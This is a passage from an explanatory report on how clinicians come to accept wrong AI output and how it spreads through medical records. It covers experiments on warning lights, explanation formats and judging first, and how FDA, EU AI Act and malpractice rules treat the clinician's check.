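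Clinicians also may not know whether a colleague used AI. In the model by Lu and colleagues, everyone knows that earlier people saw the same verdict, and a rational person allows for this. Suppose a doctor asks a 90% accurate chatbot about a patient, then reads a colleague's matching note without knowing that the colleague asked the same chatbot. She treats the note as an independent opinion and multiplies the chatbot's odds of 9 to 1 by 2.3, which gives 21 to 1. The true odds are still 9 to 1 because the note added no information. Her own contrary finding is then even less likely to change her mind.

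Outcomes can break a cascade if they are clear and reach the people who made the decision. A scan that shows a clot outweighs any number of "no clot" entries. But clinicians usually don't see what would have happened if they had acted differently. The 2001 paper by Bikhchandani and colleagues shows how a hospital can settle on an inferior treatment even though it observes every outcome. Suppose the hospital correctly expects treatment A to cure 60% of patients but expects treatment B to cure 55%, when B actually cures 70%. It starts with A, the results match its expectations, and it never has a reason to try B. Similarly, if an AI wrongly rules out clots and clinicians then order no scans, they learn only of the errors that bring patients back.

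Human groups do sometimes recover from a bad start. In the Music Lab experiment, people chose among 48 unfamiliar songs, and some could see how often others had downloaded each one. Early popularity led to more downloads, but a reanalysis found that later choices increasingly matched the songs' appeal to people who chose independently. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reports that populations of LLM agents given a similar task were generally more prone to herding than people and less able to recover, though more capable models herded less. The comparison with people is rough because the agents read lyrics instead of hearing music, and recommending a song is very different from summarising a chart. Still, the finding is a reason for caution when one AI tool drafts from a record that other AI tools helped to write.

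These calculations are probably too optimistic because they assume independent evidence. A case that misleads the AI may also mislead clinicians, as happened with the Spanish doctors who reached the same wrong diagnosis as their AI assistant without seeing its answer. Suppose clinicians are right in only 50% of the cases that the 60%-accurate AI gets wrong, but still judge their own evidence as if it were right 70% of the time. The group then corrects 33% of the AI's errors instead of 62%. Clinicians also share training and guidelines, so even without AI, ten of them may have less independent evidence than ten people with different backgrounds.

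### Networks in which clinicians improved

In two experiments, clinicians became more accurate after seeing their colleagues' judgments. In both, groups of 40 clinicians assessed the same patient through a mobile app, and the researchers connected each clinician to four anonymous peers. Everyone first estimated the patient's risk and chose a treatment alone. They then saw the average of their four peers' risk estimates and could revise their answers, and they repeated this step once. Clinicians in the control groups could also revise twice, but saw nobody else's estimates.

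*The reduction of race and gender bias in clinical treatment recommendations* (Centola, Guilbeault and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which 840 clinicians watched a video of a patient with chest pain. The patient was either a white man or a Black woman, played by actors who followed the same script. At first, 22% of clinicians recommended the guideline treatment for the man, but only 14% did for the woman. Some clinicians were in networks where they saw only their peers' risk estimates, not the treatments their peers recommended, so they could not simply have copied the better treatment. In these networks, the woman's figure rose from 14% to 27%, and the final difference between the two patients was no longer significant. In the control groups, her figure rose by only 3 points, which could be chance.

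Centola, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental evidence for structured information–sharing networks reducing medical errors*, extended the test to 2,941 clinicians and seven written cases, including heart disease, back pain and diabetes. The average accuracy of the risk estimates rose by 5.0 percentage points in the networks and 2.5 points in the control groups. The control groups also took a second and third look at each case, so half of the networks' improvement came from the peers.

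Clinicians who were least accurate at first gained the most. The bottom quarter improved by 14.5 points more in the networks than in the control groups, while the top half did about equally well in both. Simple averaging would have pulled the best clinicians towards the worst. Centola and colleagues attribute the result to the fact that accurate people tend to revise their estimates less, so the others move towards them.

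These results suggest that seeing colleagues' judgments is not harmful in itself. They do not contradict the cascade model, because the networks removed most of the conditions for a cascade. Every clinician formed a judgment before seeing anyone else's, and a risk estimate can show a small doubt that a yes-or-no answer would hide. The researchers also gave everyone the same number of connections, so no senior doctor dominated. By contrast, clinicians read a medical record one after another, often before they examine the patient.

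A shared AI could weaken the benefit, but the experiments did not include one. Averaging works because people's separate errors partly cancel out. If an AI had pulled all 40 first estimates 10 points too low, the average would still be 10 points too low. If some clinicians had instead resisted the AI, they would be the most accurate, and the group would improve only if they kept their estimates while the others moved closer to them.

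### Different systems can share an error

Clinicians who use different AI systems may still encounter the same error, because systems from different companies can learn from much of the same text and search the same literature. In *Recursive Organization Improvement*, a preprint about teams of people and AI agents, Wang (2026) argues that different model names don't prove that systems are independent, since shared training data, common tools and difficult tasks can lead to the same errors. Wang, who works for CataX AI, also constructs a case in which no one can tell from the record whether two reviewers agreed because they shared an error or because one copied the other. The result is theoretical and doesn't establish how often real clinical systems make the same errors.

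The test with planted false details gives an indirect indication. In an average case, about four of the six models accepted the same detail because they had all received it as input, as different tools would if they read the same medical record. If a chart lists a false penicillin allergy, having a second company's system summarise it gives the hospital little protection.

Even partial overlap between two systems makes their agreement much less reassuring. Suppose two systems answer a yes-or-no question, and each is wrong 10% of the time.

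| Overlap between the tools' errors | Both right | Both wrong | Chance that a shared answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors are independent | 81% | 1% | 1.2% |
| Half of each tool's errors are shared | 85% | 5% | 5.6% |
| All errors are shared | 90% | 10% | 10% |

A doctor who checks one chatbot's answer against another's may overestimate how much this reduces the risk of error, because both tools can make the same mistakes. If their errors were independent, the check would reduce a 10% risk to about 1%, but if they share half of their errors, the risk is still almost 6%. The second answer may also make her less willing to trust a contrary finding of her own. How useful it is to give clinicians advice from different AI systems therefore depends on how often the systems make the same mistakes, which a hospital can find out only by testing them on the same cases.

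## What reduces the acceptance and spread of wrong output?

Researchers have tested several ways to make clinicians less likely to accept wrong output, including warning lights, different kinds of explanation, and asking for their own judgment first. Few of the measures meant to limit its spread have been tested on clinicians, and some have been tested only in simulations.

A good measure makes clinicians less likely to accept wrong output without making them less likely to accept correct output. If a trial reports only an average across correct and wrong output, readers can't tell whether the measure did both.

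### A traffic light beside each recommendation

The group that ran the Pakistani trial of flawed ChatGPT recommendations has since tested two cues meant to reduce automation bias. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (preprint, June 2026), Qazi, Ali and colleagues randomly assigned 72 physicians with some training in AI to diagnose six written cases with or without the cues. The physicians could consult a ChatGPT-5.1 recommendation for each case, and three of the six recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

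The first cue was ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests. The second was a percentage and a coloured light for the recommendation at hand. The trial's registration, on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, explains how the light works:

1. Three LLMs (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rate their confidence in the recommendation.
2. The software averages the three ratings.
3. The light is red if the average is below ChatGPT's accuracy on the standard tests, green if all three ratings are 100%, and orange otherwise.

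One of the three raters is the same model that gives the advice. Suppose ChatGPT's test accuracy is 85%. Ratings of 90%, 70% and 60% average 73%, which is below 85%, so the light turns red. But one model that detects an error may not be enough to turn the light red. If the other two rate a wrong recommendation at 100%, that model has to rate it below 55% to bring the average under 85%.

If all three models share the error, the light makes matters worse. Three ratings of 95% produce an orange light and a high percentage next to a wrong diagnosis, which the physician may take as support from three sources. The trial probably tested the light under favourable conditions, because the researchers planted the errors and a model may detect a planted error more easily than one it would make itself.

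Qazi and colleagues report that physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The abstract gives one average for all six cases and does not separate the flawed recommendations from the sound ones. Since there were three of each,

average gain = (gain on flawed cases + gain on sound cases) ÷ 2

If the cues made no difference on the sound cases, physicians gained 15.2 points on the flawed ones. If the cues made physicians doubt good advice, and they lost 5 points on the sound cases as a result, they gained 20.2 points on the flawed ones. The cues could also have helped on the sound cases, because a high rating might persuade a physician to accept good advice she would otherwise have ignored.

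At least part of the gain probably came from the flawed cases, though, which were the trial's main target. In the group's first trial, physicians who saw unaltered recommendations scored 84.9%, which left about 15 points for improvement. If physicians without cues did equally well on the sound cases in the second trial, those cases could account for the whole 7.6 points only if physicians with cues scored perfectly on them. This comparison is loose because the second trial used a newer model. It is also unclear whether physicians continued to accept good advice as often as before.

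The trial also can't show which of the two cues helped, because the same physicians saw both.

The light would be less informative in ordinary practice, where most recommendations are right. Suppose it turns red for 80% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones. In a trial where half of the recommendations are wrong, 89% of red lights would mark an error, but only 30% would if 5% of recommendations were wrong. A physician who finds that most red lights are false alarms may start to ignore them, as many doctors do with prescribing alerts.

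In a trial listed by UCSF, clinicians see a 95% confidence interval with each AI prediction for patients with chest pain or breathlessness.

### Errors of omission on images

A light that rates each AI recommendation can't warn of a cancer that the AI left unmarked, because there is no recommendation to rate. These omissions did great harm in the eye-tracking study of British breast-screening readers, but readers seem to cope better with false marks. Diagnostic Imaging (2026), a trade outlet, reports that radiologists still recognised most healthy images as healthy (good specificity) when the AI wrongly flagged something.

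A hospital could therefore set the AI to mark more areas, accepting more false marks in exchange for fewer missed cancers. This would probably slow readers down. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, readers took 34 seconds on cases with four or more marks and 25 seconds on cases with none, though some of the difference may come from harder images. Too many false marks could also lead readers to ignore the true ones, so the best setting would have to be found by testing.

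### How the AI explains its answer

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of presenting GPT-4's diagnoses to radiologists. The 101 US radiologists each received 20 cases, with a short description and at least one CT or MRI image per case. A control group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's answer as a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with a short justification for each, or step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis.

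Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the control group. Those who saw the list of diagnoses were 2.5 points more accurate, and those who saw only a single diagnosis were 5.0 points more accurate, but either difference could be due to chance. The next table shows how often the radiologists gave the same diagnosis as the AI, counting only the first diagnosis on the list. The ranges cover cases with correct and incorrect GPT-4 explanations.

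| Format | Same diagnosis when the AI was right | Same diagnosis when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Bare diagnosis | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 91–94% | 30% |

Radiologists did worst on both counts with the list. This is surprising because medical teachers recommend such lists to keep doctors from settling on one diagnosis too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, so radiologists stop considering others. That would explain why they missed diagnoses outside the list, but not why so many chose the first one on it.

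Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians identify the AI's errors. Their figures support this when the comparison is with the list, but radiologists shown the bare diagnosis matched wrong answers about as often as those shown step-by-step reasoning. The step-by-step group scored 7.2 points higher than the bare-diagnosis group, partly because it got better advice. GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step and in 15 when it gave a bare diagnosis. If radiologists accept 90% of right answers, the additional right answer could account for up to 4.5 of the 7.2 points.

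Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage in a statistical model that adjusted for whether the advice was correct. But the advantage disappeared in the cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong. In those cases, radiologists were 94.0% accurate with the reasoning, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with the bare diagnosis. The figures for wrong advice also come from very few cases: four for the step-by-step format, five for the bare diagnosis and seven for the list. The warning about lists therefore seems better founded than the recommendation of step-by-step reasoning, and neither has been tested with newer models in routine care.

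Explanations can also make clinicians more likely to accept AI advice, whether it is right or wrong. Applied Radiology's *Study Says Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* describes an experiment that compared local explanations, which highlight the relevant part of an image, with global ones, which show similar images from earlier cases. When the advice was right, physicians were 92.8% accurate with local explanations and 85.3% accurate with global ones. When it was wrong, they were 23.6% and 26.1% accurate. Local explanations would therefore give higher average accuracy unless the AI was wrong more than three-quarters of the time, but a hospital that chose them for that reason would have slightly lower accuracy when the AI was wrong.

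Results on explanations conflict. The explanations that Jabbour and colleagues tested brought no clear improvement when the model was biased, but AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports an experiment in which explanations significantly reduced how often radiologists followed wrong advice. The displays called "explanations" differ too much to be judged as a group, so a hospital would have to test the one it plans to use.

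### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

A clinician who records her own judgment before seeing the AI's answer can compare the two. In the alien-medicine puzzles, people under time pressure agreed with fewer poor recommendations when they had answered first.

Radiologists gained less from reading the image before seeing the advice. In the experiment that AuntMinnieEurope describes, they followed wrong advice in 65 of 180 cases (36.1%) when they saw the advice first. When they read the image first, they still changed a correct reading to a wrong one in 61 of 180 cases (33.9%). The first figure may include errors that the radiologists would have made without the advice, while the second excludes such errors. Reading first may therefore have protected them even less than the small difference suggests.

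*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) measured the extra time required and the effect on overall performance. Seventy US physicians worked through written cases with a version of GPT-4 customised for collaboration. One group saw the AI's analysis first. The other group recorded their own answers, pasted them into the system with the case, and then received the AI's analysis and a comparison of it with their answers.

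| Measure | AI first | Physician first |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 85% | 82% |
| Average time per case | 631 seconds | 688 seconds |
| Time per case, without participants who ignored the instructions | 631 seconds | 723 seconds |

Chance could explain the 3-point difference in scores and the 57-second difference in time, but not the 92-second difference among physicians who followed the instructions. An extra 57 to 92 seconds per case would add 19 to 31 minutes to a clinician's day of 20 cases. Physicians who saw the AI first also scored 8.9% higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most for the patient.

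These results don't show that seeing the AI first is safer. The AI alone scored 87% and physicians without it scored 75%, and the researchers did not plant errors. When advice is that good, anything that makes physicians follow it more tends to raise their scores. Spitzer and colleagues cite earlier research in which suggestions improved accuracy only if physicians received them before forming their own hypotheses. Judging first may therefore make clinicians less receptive to right advice as well as wrong advice, so it is most useful when the AI is less accurate or the clinician is highly skilled.

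Physicians who made their own judgment before consulting the AI still changed their answers afterward. Their scores on the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

In the same trial, the physicians' initial diagnoses influenced the AI when it saw them before answering, even though it was instructed to analyse the case independently. In a sample of 29 cases from each group, the AI's analysis included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases when it had seen them, but in only 3% when it had answered first. A clinician who wants a second opinion should therefore write down her judgment but keep it out of the prompt until the AI has answered.

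Making a judgment before reading the AI's output could also help clinicians catch omissions. The family doctor in the calf case could write down "possible clot, long flight, order ultrasound" before opening the scribe's draft, and might then notice that the draft leaves out the flight. This would take a few seconds instead of a minute or more, but it appears untested.

### Training

The 20-hour course in AI literacy did not prevent the drop in performance in the first Pakistani trial, although we don't know how untrained physicians would have done. The second trial required participants to have at least ten hours of training, including practice in evaluating an LLM's output. The cues still improved their scores, so this kind of training evidently did not make a warning at the moment of decision unnecessary.

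General lessons about hallucination may not help much because clinicians still won't know which drafts contain one. Practice with realistic errors could be more useful. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot exercise for second-year medical students that combined a lecture on AI's limits with practice using a chatbot. It also notes that evidence on automation bias at this stage of training is limited.

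Another option is to give clinicians feedback on their performance. In *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?* (2025), clinicians diagnosed prostate cancer from MRI images in two rounds. In the first, they made their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's prediction. They later received figures on their own accuracy, the AI's accuracy and their accuracy with the AI. In the second round, they saw the AI's prediction straight away. Because clinicians in the second round had received feedback and also saw the prediction earlier, a difference in accuracy between the rounds can't show the effect of feedback alone. Feedback also has to include enough information to expose the error. The doctors who treated patients with an invented disease saw 60 outcomes and still believed a false label.

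### Measures against spread

Clinicians will accept some errors whatever a hospital does, so the hospital also needs to keep those errors from spreading to colleagues. There is much less evidence on how to do this.

| Measure | Tests with clinicians | Simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Labels that keep the origin of AI text visible | Only of labels on advice, not in records | None known |
| Links from each statement to its source | No direct test known | None known |
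| Independent judgments that colleagues then share | Yes, but without AI | None needed to show the effect |
| Different AI systems for different clinicians | None known | Yes |
| Checks that colleagues can see | None known | Yes |
| Protected time for review | Only experiments with time limits | None known |

A label that survives copying would show that a statement began as AI text, even after a clinician has signed it. In the false penicillin allergy case, six documents repeated one AI scribe's error. A permanent label would show the surgeon that all six came from one unverified draft.

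A label naming the source of a statement may not make clinicians doubt the statement. In the 2021 X-ray experiment, physicians relied on advice about equally whether it was labeled as coming from an AI or a radiologist. But the label still helps clinicians count the evidence, because without it they can't tell whether two records of an allergy are independent or one was copied from the other.

A label on each statement in a clinical note could record whether someone had checked the statement and against what. A single label on the whole note would soon lose its value, because every note would carry one in a hospital where every doctor uses an AI scribe. The software would also have to preserve each statement's label when a clinician copies the statement or another AI system rewords it. A doctor who corrected a wrong allergy entry could then find and correct the copies, which is almost impossible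 today.

**Links.** A link from a statement to the part of the recording, chart or guideline that supports it makes checking cheaper. If a link shortens the 3-minute check in the earlier example to 30 seconds, and the check still finds the same share of errors, the harm that justifies it falls from 188 minutes to

0.5 ÷ (0.02 × 0.8) ≈ 31 minutes

If medical AI linked its advice to the source, it would be worth checking for many more errors, even on a busy day. The link has to open the exact passage, because a model can cite a real guideline that contradicts its advice, as GPT-4 did with early HIV treatment.

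Links to sources work best against invented facts, because an ultrasound that nobody performed has no source to link to. They don't reveal omissions, since a flight left out of a summary has no line to attach a link to. They also can't show that the source is true. A working link from a chart summary to the false allergy in an old note would lead the reader to the same error. Links also help only if clinicians open them and read the source. In the radiology experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, the correctness of the AI's explanation made little difference to acceptance, which suggests that many readers don't examine supporting material closely.

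### Second readers and different AI systems

A second reader helps most when she assesses the patient before she sees the AI's answer or her colleague's conclusion. In the networks where clinicians improved after seeing their peers' risk estimates, they had made their own estimates first, though without AI. In a hospital, the record system could hide earlier conclusions until the second reader has entered her own, while still showing her the test results and examination findings.

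Independent readings are expensive, so hospitals need to choose where to use them, and a warning light could help. With the assumed rates above and 5% of recommendations wrong, red lights would mark 13.5% of all recommendations, including 80% of the wrong ones. A department that sent only the red recommendations to a second reader would still miss the errors that all the rating models share, so it should also send some orange and green recommendations, chosen at random.

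Lu and colleagues simulated two ways to reduce the spread of wrong output in a model of people judging news stories. One showed different AI signals to different people, and the other called in an expert when a cascade was slow to form. Showing different signals helped more reliably across variations in the AI's accuracy and in how much weight people gave it. Expert review helped mainly when people still relied partly on their own impressions, because people who all follow the AI agree too quickly to trigger the review.

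Simple arithmetic shows what different systems could add for clinicians, and what limits the gain. Suppose three colleagues use three systems that are each wrong 10% of the time, and each colleague simply reports her system's answer to a yes-or-no question. If the systems' errors are independent, the majority answer is wrong in

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

or 2.8% of cases, compared with 10% if all three use the same system. But if all three systems share half of their errors, the majority is wrong at least 5% of the time.

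Using different systems also has drawbacks that the simulation leaves out. A hospital has to buy, test and update each one, and staff who move between departments have less chance to learn how any one system behaves. If one system is clearly worse, the patients whose doctors use it receive worse advice. Diversity makes most sense for cases that several clinicians will judge anyway, such as a cancer patient whose treatment a team discusses. A patient who sees only one doctor doesn't benefit when another doctor uses a different system.

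### Visible checks and the time to make them

In the simulation by Biswas, people stopped verifying the AI's answers when they saw others accept them unchecked. Verification recovered when people could see how many of their contacts had verified an answer, which made verifying more attractive. It also recovered when the influence of unchecked use was weakened.

The result depends on Biswas's assumption that seeing others check output influences clinicians more than three times as strongly as seeing others use it unchecked (1.0 compared with 0.3). The simulation shows that a strong enough norm of checking can restore checking, but it is unknown whether real clinicians respond that strongly.

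A visible check could be a line in the note such as "Compared with imaging list: no ultrasound on file", with the doctor's name. Unlike a signature, this would give colleagues evidence. A tick box marked "AI text reviewed" would be much weaker, because a hurried clinician can tick it without reading anything. Colleagues might then trust the note more because of a check that never happened. The record system could reduce this risk by recording which source the clinician opened.

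Clinicians need time to check AI output, and hospitals can protect that time by scheduling fewer patients or setting aside part of the day. No experiment appears to have tested this with clinicians checking AI-generated notes. The time-limit studies give some reason to expect a modest benefit.

The benefit of protected review time may also take a while to appear. In the puzzle experiments, people who had worked with a timer kept the same pace after it was removed. A hospital that tests protected review time for a week could therefore conclude too early that it doesn't work. The hospital will learn more if it gives clinicians a specific task for that time, such as comparing every drug, allergy and test result with its source.

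### Monitoring edits and sampled errors

The share of AI drafts that clinicians edit is easy to measure but hard to interpret. If this share falls from 80% to 40% over a year, the drafts may have improved or the clinicians may have stopped reading them. A high share isn't reassuring either, as the trial of emergency discharge summaries showed.

When clinicians edit AI drafts less, the drafts may have improved or review may have weakened. A hospital can tell which by checking a random sample of signed notes against an independent source, such as a recording of the visit. If the signed notes contain no more errors than before, the drafts have probably improved. If errors have risen, review has probably weakened. The hospital must apply the same standard each time, because a stricter or more lenient reviewer can change the error rate more than the software does.

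A hospital that checks only a small sample of notes can easily miss a serious rise in errors. Suppose 1% of signed notes normally contain a serious error and a software update raises this to 3%. The hospital investigates whenever a month's sample contains more errors than a set limit.

| Notes sampled per month | Errors that trigger an investigation | False alarm in a normal month | Chance of detecting the rise in a given month |
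|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 or more | 8% | 58% |
| 400 | 8 or more | 5% | 91% |

If each note takes ten minutes to check, the larger sample requires about 67 hours a month. A large hospital can spare that time more easily than a family practice, which might have to pool its results with other practices that use the same scribe. Diagnostic Imaging reports on an editorial that recommends routine local audits of AI performance, and the outlet singles out the period after software updates. A hospital could take larger samples after updates and smaller ones in between.

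A hospital could also use a classifier, as Tao and colleagues did in their trial of the PreA chatbot, to look for broad differences between notes written with and without a tool. It could get a comparison group by introducing the tool in one department at a time.

None of these methods directly measures whether clinicians would catch an error. A hospital could measure this by giving them practice drafts for fictitious patients, with known errors among many correct statements. Telling clinicians afterwards what they missed would give them feedback they don't get in daily work, where errors are rare. The results should include the correct statements they deleted as well as the errors they let through, because a doctor who deletes everything she can't immediately confirm would catch every false allergy but also remove some real ones.

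## What do regulators and courts expect of the clinician who checks the AI?

Regulators and courts generally expect the clinician to catch an AI's errors before they harm a patient. They assume that a clinician who can review an output independently will do so, and will overrule it when it is wrong. Experiments in which clinicians were given wrong advice provide good reason to doubt this assumption. The law can also make the clinician's review worse, because a doctor who believes that courts punish those who overrule an AI has a reason to defer to it.

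### Which decision support the US regulates

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, including some software. In 2016, Congress excluded part of clinical decision support from the legal definition of a device, so developers can sell that part without the agency's clearance or approval. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency applies the law. Software is exempt if it meets all four of these criteria:

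1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, or signals from laboratory instruments and monitors.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

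In the calf case, software that searches an ultrasound image for a clot fails the first criterion and remains a device, even if the doctor could easily check its result. A program that suggests diagnoses from the doctor's typed description of the leg could be exempt, but only if she can review the basis for its suggestions.

The FDA recommends that developers identify the information the software uses, describe in plain language how they built and tested it, and show the clinician when a patient's data are missing. In one of the FDA's examples, a program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram fails the fourth criterion partly because the clinician cannot see which variables influenced its recommendations.

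Such information lets clinicians check the AI, but they may not do so. The FDA says that some developers may need to test usability, but it does not ask them to show that users notice wrong recommendations. In several of its examples of exempt software, it simply expects the user to have enough time and training. Clinicians' ability to check may also decline as they use AI. AHRQ warns that a radiologist who relies on AI may gradually become less proficient at reading images without it.

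The fourth criterion is especially hard to apply to an LLM, because the explanation it gives may not reflect how it reached its answer. Comparing the explanation with a guideline helps the clinician check the answer but does not show her the basis on which the software produced it.

### How the FDA has used automation bias

The FDA's September 2022 guidance significantly narrowed the exemption compared with the agency's 2019 draft, according to Akin Gump's *FDA Changes Direction in Final CDS Guidance*. Innolitics' *FDA Guidance Clinical Decision Support Software* reproduces the text, which shows that automation bias was central to the agency's reasoning. The FDA argued that clinicians are more likely to accept an answer when the software gives only one instead of a list, and that they have too little time to consider other information when they must act urgently. It concluded that software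 that gives a single specific answer, or that is used for urgent decisions, directs clinicians instead of supporting them and therefore fails the third criterion.

King & Spalding's *FDA's Final Clinical Decision Support Guidance* objects that the law's test is only whether the software supports or provides recommendations. The objection is strong because a single urgent recommendation is still a recommendation. The concern about urgency fits better under the fourth criterion, since a clinician without time cannot review the basis for a recommendation. The FDA largely moved that concern there when it revised the guidance in January 2026.

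| Software feature | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| A single recommendation | Fails the third criterion | The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria |
| A risk score | Fails the third criterion | The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules for some scores, such as the risk of future heart disease, but still regulates a prediction for the next 24 hours |
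| Support for urgent decisions | Fails the third and fourth criteria | Fails the fourth criterion |
| The role of automation bias | A reason for concern about single answers and urgent decisions | A reason for concern about urgent decisions |

The first version of the revision, dated 6 January, still mentioned urgent decisions under the third criterion. The National Law Review thought this might be an oversight. The FDA deleted the reference on 29 January. FDA commissioner Marty Makary presented the revision as a way to cut unnecessary regulation, but Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that it is not a fundamental deregulatory shift, because many existing policies remain.

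The FDA's change on single recommendations could still make wrong diagnoses harder to catch. The agency now accepts software that offers one diagnosis when the alternatives are highly improbable. The National Law Review notes that the agency does not explain how it will judge whether only one option is appropriate. In daily use, the software will often determine this. If it wrongly rates a clot as highly improbable, the doctor will see only "muscle strain" when she needs to see the alternative.

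A list may not protect the clinician either. In an experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists accepted wrong answers more often when they came in a list, which is weak evidence against the FDA's earlier assumption that lists are safer.

Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) criticises the FDA for supporting its concern about automation bias with a single paper from 2004, before smartphones were common. The paper's age alone is a weak objection. Newer experiments give a better reason for caution, because a time limit had only a small effect on the pathology experts. But the FDA can justify regulating software for urgent decisions even if time pressure has little effect on automation bias, because the software fails the fourth criterion if the clinician has no time to review the basis for its recommendation.

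The FDA's guidance considers how soon a clinician must make a decision, but not how many other outputs she has to check. A drafted reply to a patient is rarely urgent, yet a doctor with 40 of them may have only seconds for each. Much generated text may also fall outside the test, because the agency oversees only software that meets the definition of a device.

### The EU's duty of human oversight

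The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. Under Article 14, providers must design each system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, and override or stop it. Providers must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. Hospitals that use such a system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

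In medicine, the duty mainly covers AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and that EU device law requires an independent body to assess before sale. This includes much software for diagnosis and treatment. The Act separately lists systems for triaging emergency patients as high-risk. An AI scribe that only drafts notes may fall outside both groups, although a false line in its draft can mislead as many colleagues as a wrong diagnosis can.

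These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists individually, such as emergency triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Naming automation bias in law is useful because a system's design then has to account for the overseer's own limits. But awareness is a modest goal, since wrong recommendations still misled physicians in the Pakistani trial after a 20-hour course. A provider can give overseers clear warnings and an override button without showing that these help them catch more errors. The Act requires two people to verify a result separately only for certain biometric identification systems, so in medicine it can leave the whole check to one clinician.

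### Mock jurors and the radiologist who overruled the AI

Courts examine the clinician's check in malpractice cases, after a patient has been harmed. To find for the patient, jurors usually have to decide that the clinician breached a duty of care and that the breach caused the harm. To study how an AI's advice affects these judgments, researchers have given members of the public invented cases to judge.

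One such study, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026 by researchers from Brown University, Seton Hall and Penn State, tested whether the way a radiologist works with AI changes how jurors judge her. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, the study's preprint, describes how 282 participants read about a hypothetical malpractice case in which a radiologist overruled an AI that had correctly flagged an abnormality. Nearly 75% of participants found a breach of duty when she had read the scan only once, compared with 53% when she had read it both before and after the AI's flag. If the researchers divided the participants evenly, the 95% confidence interval for this difference is about 11 to 33 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

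The radiologist made the same wrong decision in both versions, so jurors seem to have judged how carefully she worked as well as whether she was right. They may simply think that someone who looks twice takes more care. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* reports another suggestion, that a single reading may look like passive deference to the AI, which is odd because this radiologist had rejected the AI's advice.

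Reading an image twice, before and after seeing the AI's advice, may protect the radiologist in court more than it protects her patients. In an earlier radiology experiment, reading the image first barely reduced the harm from wrong advice. AJMC (2026), a managed-care news outlet, reports that nobody knows whether a double reading would reduce liability when the AI misses an abnormality. An independent first reading should matter most to patients in that situation, because no flag prompts a second look.

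In a related study in *NEJM AI*, mock jurors considered a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. They sided with the patient more often when AI had flagged the abnormality than when it had agreed with the radiologist that nothing was wrong. When the AI had flagged it, 72.9% sided with the patient in the brain bleed case and 78.7% in the lung cancer case. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) brought the study wide attention in November 2026, but the study is very probably *Randomized study of the impact of AI on perceived legal liability for radiologists*, a 2025 paper by Bernstein and colleagues that a second article from AJMC (2026) lists.

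Bettelheim does not give the percentages for agreement, so his report shows the direction of the effect but not its size. He reports that fewer jurors ruled against the radiologist when they learned the AI's error rate. If jurors learn that nine in ten of an AI's flags are false alarms, they can see why a careful radiologist might dismiss one that turns out to be right.

The pattern may extend beyond radiology. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave each of 2,000 US adults one of four scenarios in which an AI recommended standard or nonstandard treatment and a physician accepted or rejected the advice. The patient was harmed in every scenario. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) summarise the US experiments as showing that lay jurors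 are more likely to hold physicians liable when they reject AI recommendations. They add that this may not hold in countries where court-appointed experts, not jurors, determine liability. Such experts may know more than jurors about how often these systems err.

### How liability can reward deference

A clinician can also face a claim for following an AI that was wrong. A paper by Medical Protection, a UK organisation that defends health professionals, calls the clinician's position a bind (described in Phillips, 2026, *Doctors, Bots And The Buck*). If a doctor rejects good advice and the patient suffers, a lawyer can say she ignored the warning, but a doctor who follows bad advice may become the "liability sink", the obvious target for a claim, despite having little control over the software.

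Whether the law encourages deference depends on how the two penalties compare. Suppose a clinician disagrees with an AI and thinks there is a chance p that it is right. Let O be the expected legal cost of wrongly overruling it, and F the expected legal cost of wrongly following it. Following carries the lower legal risk when

p > F ÷ (O + F)

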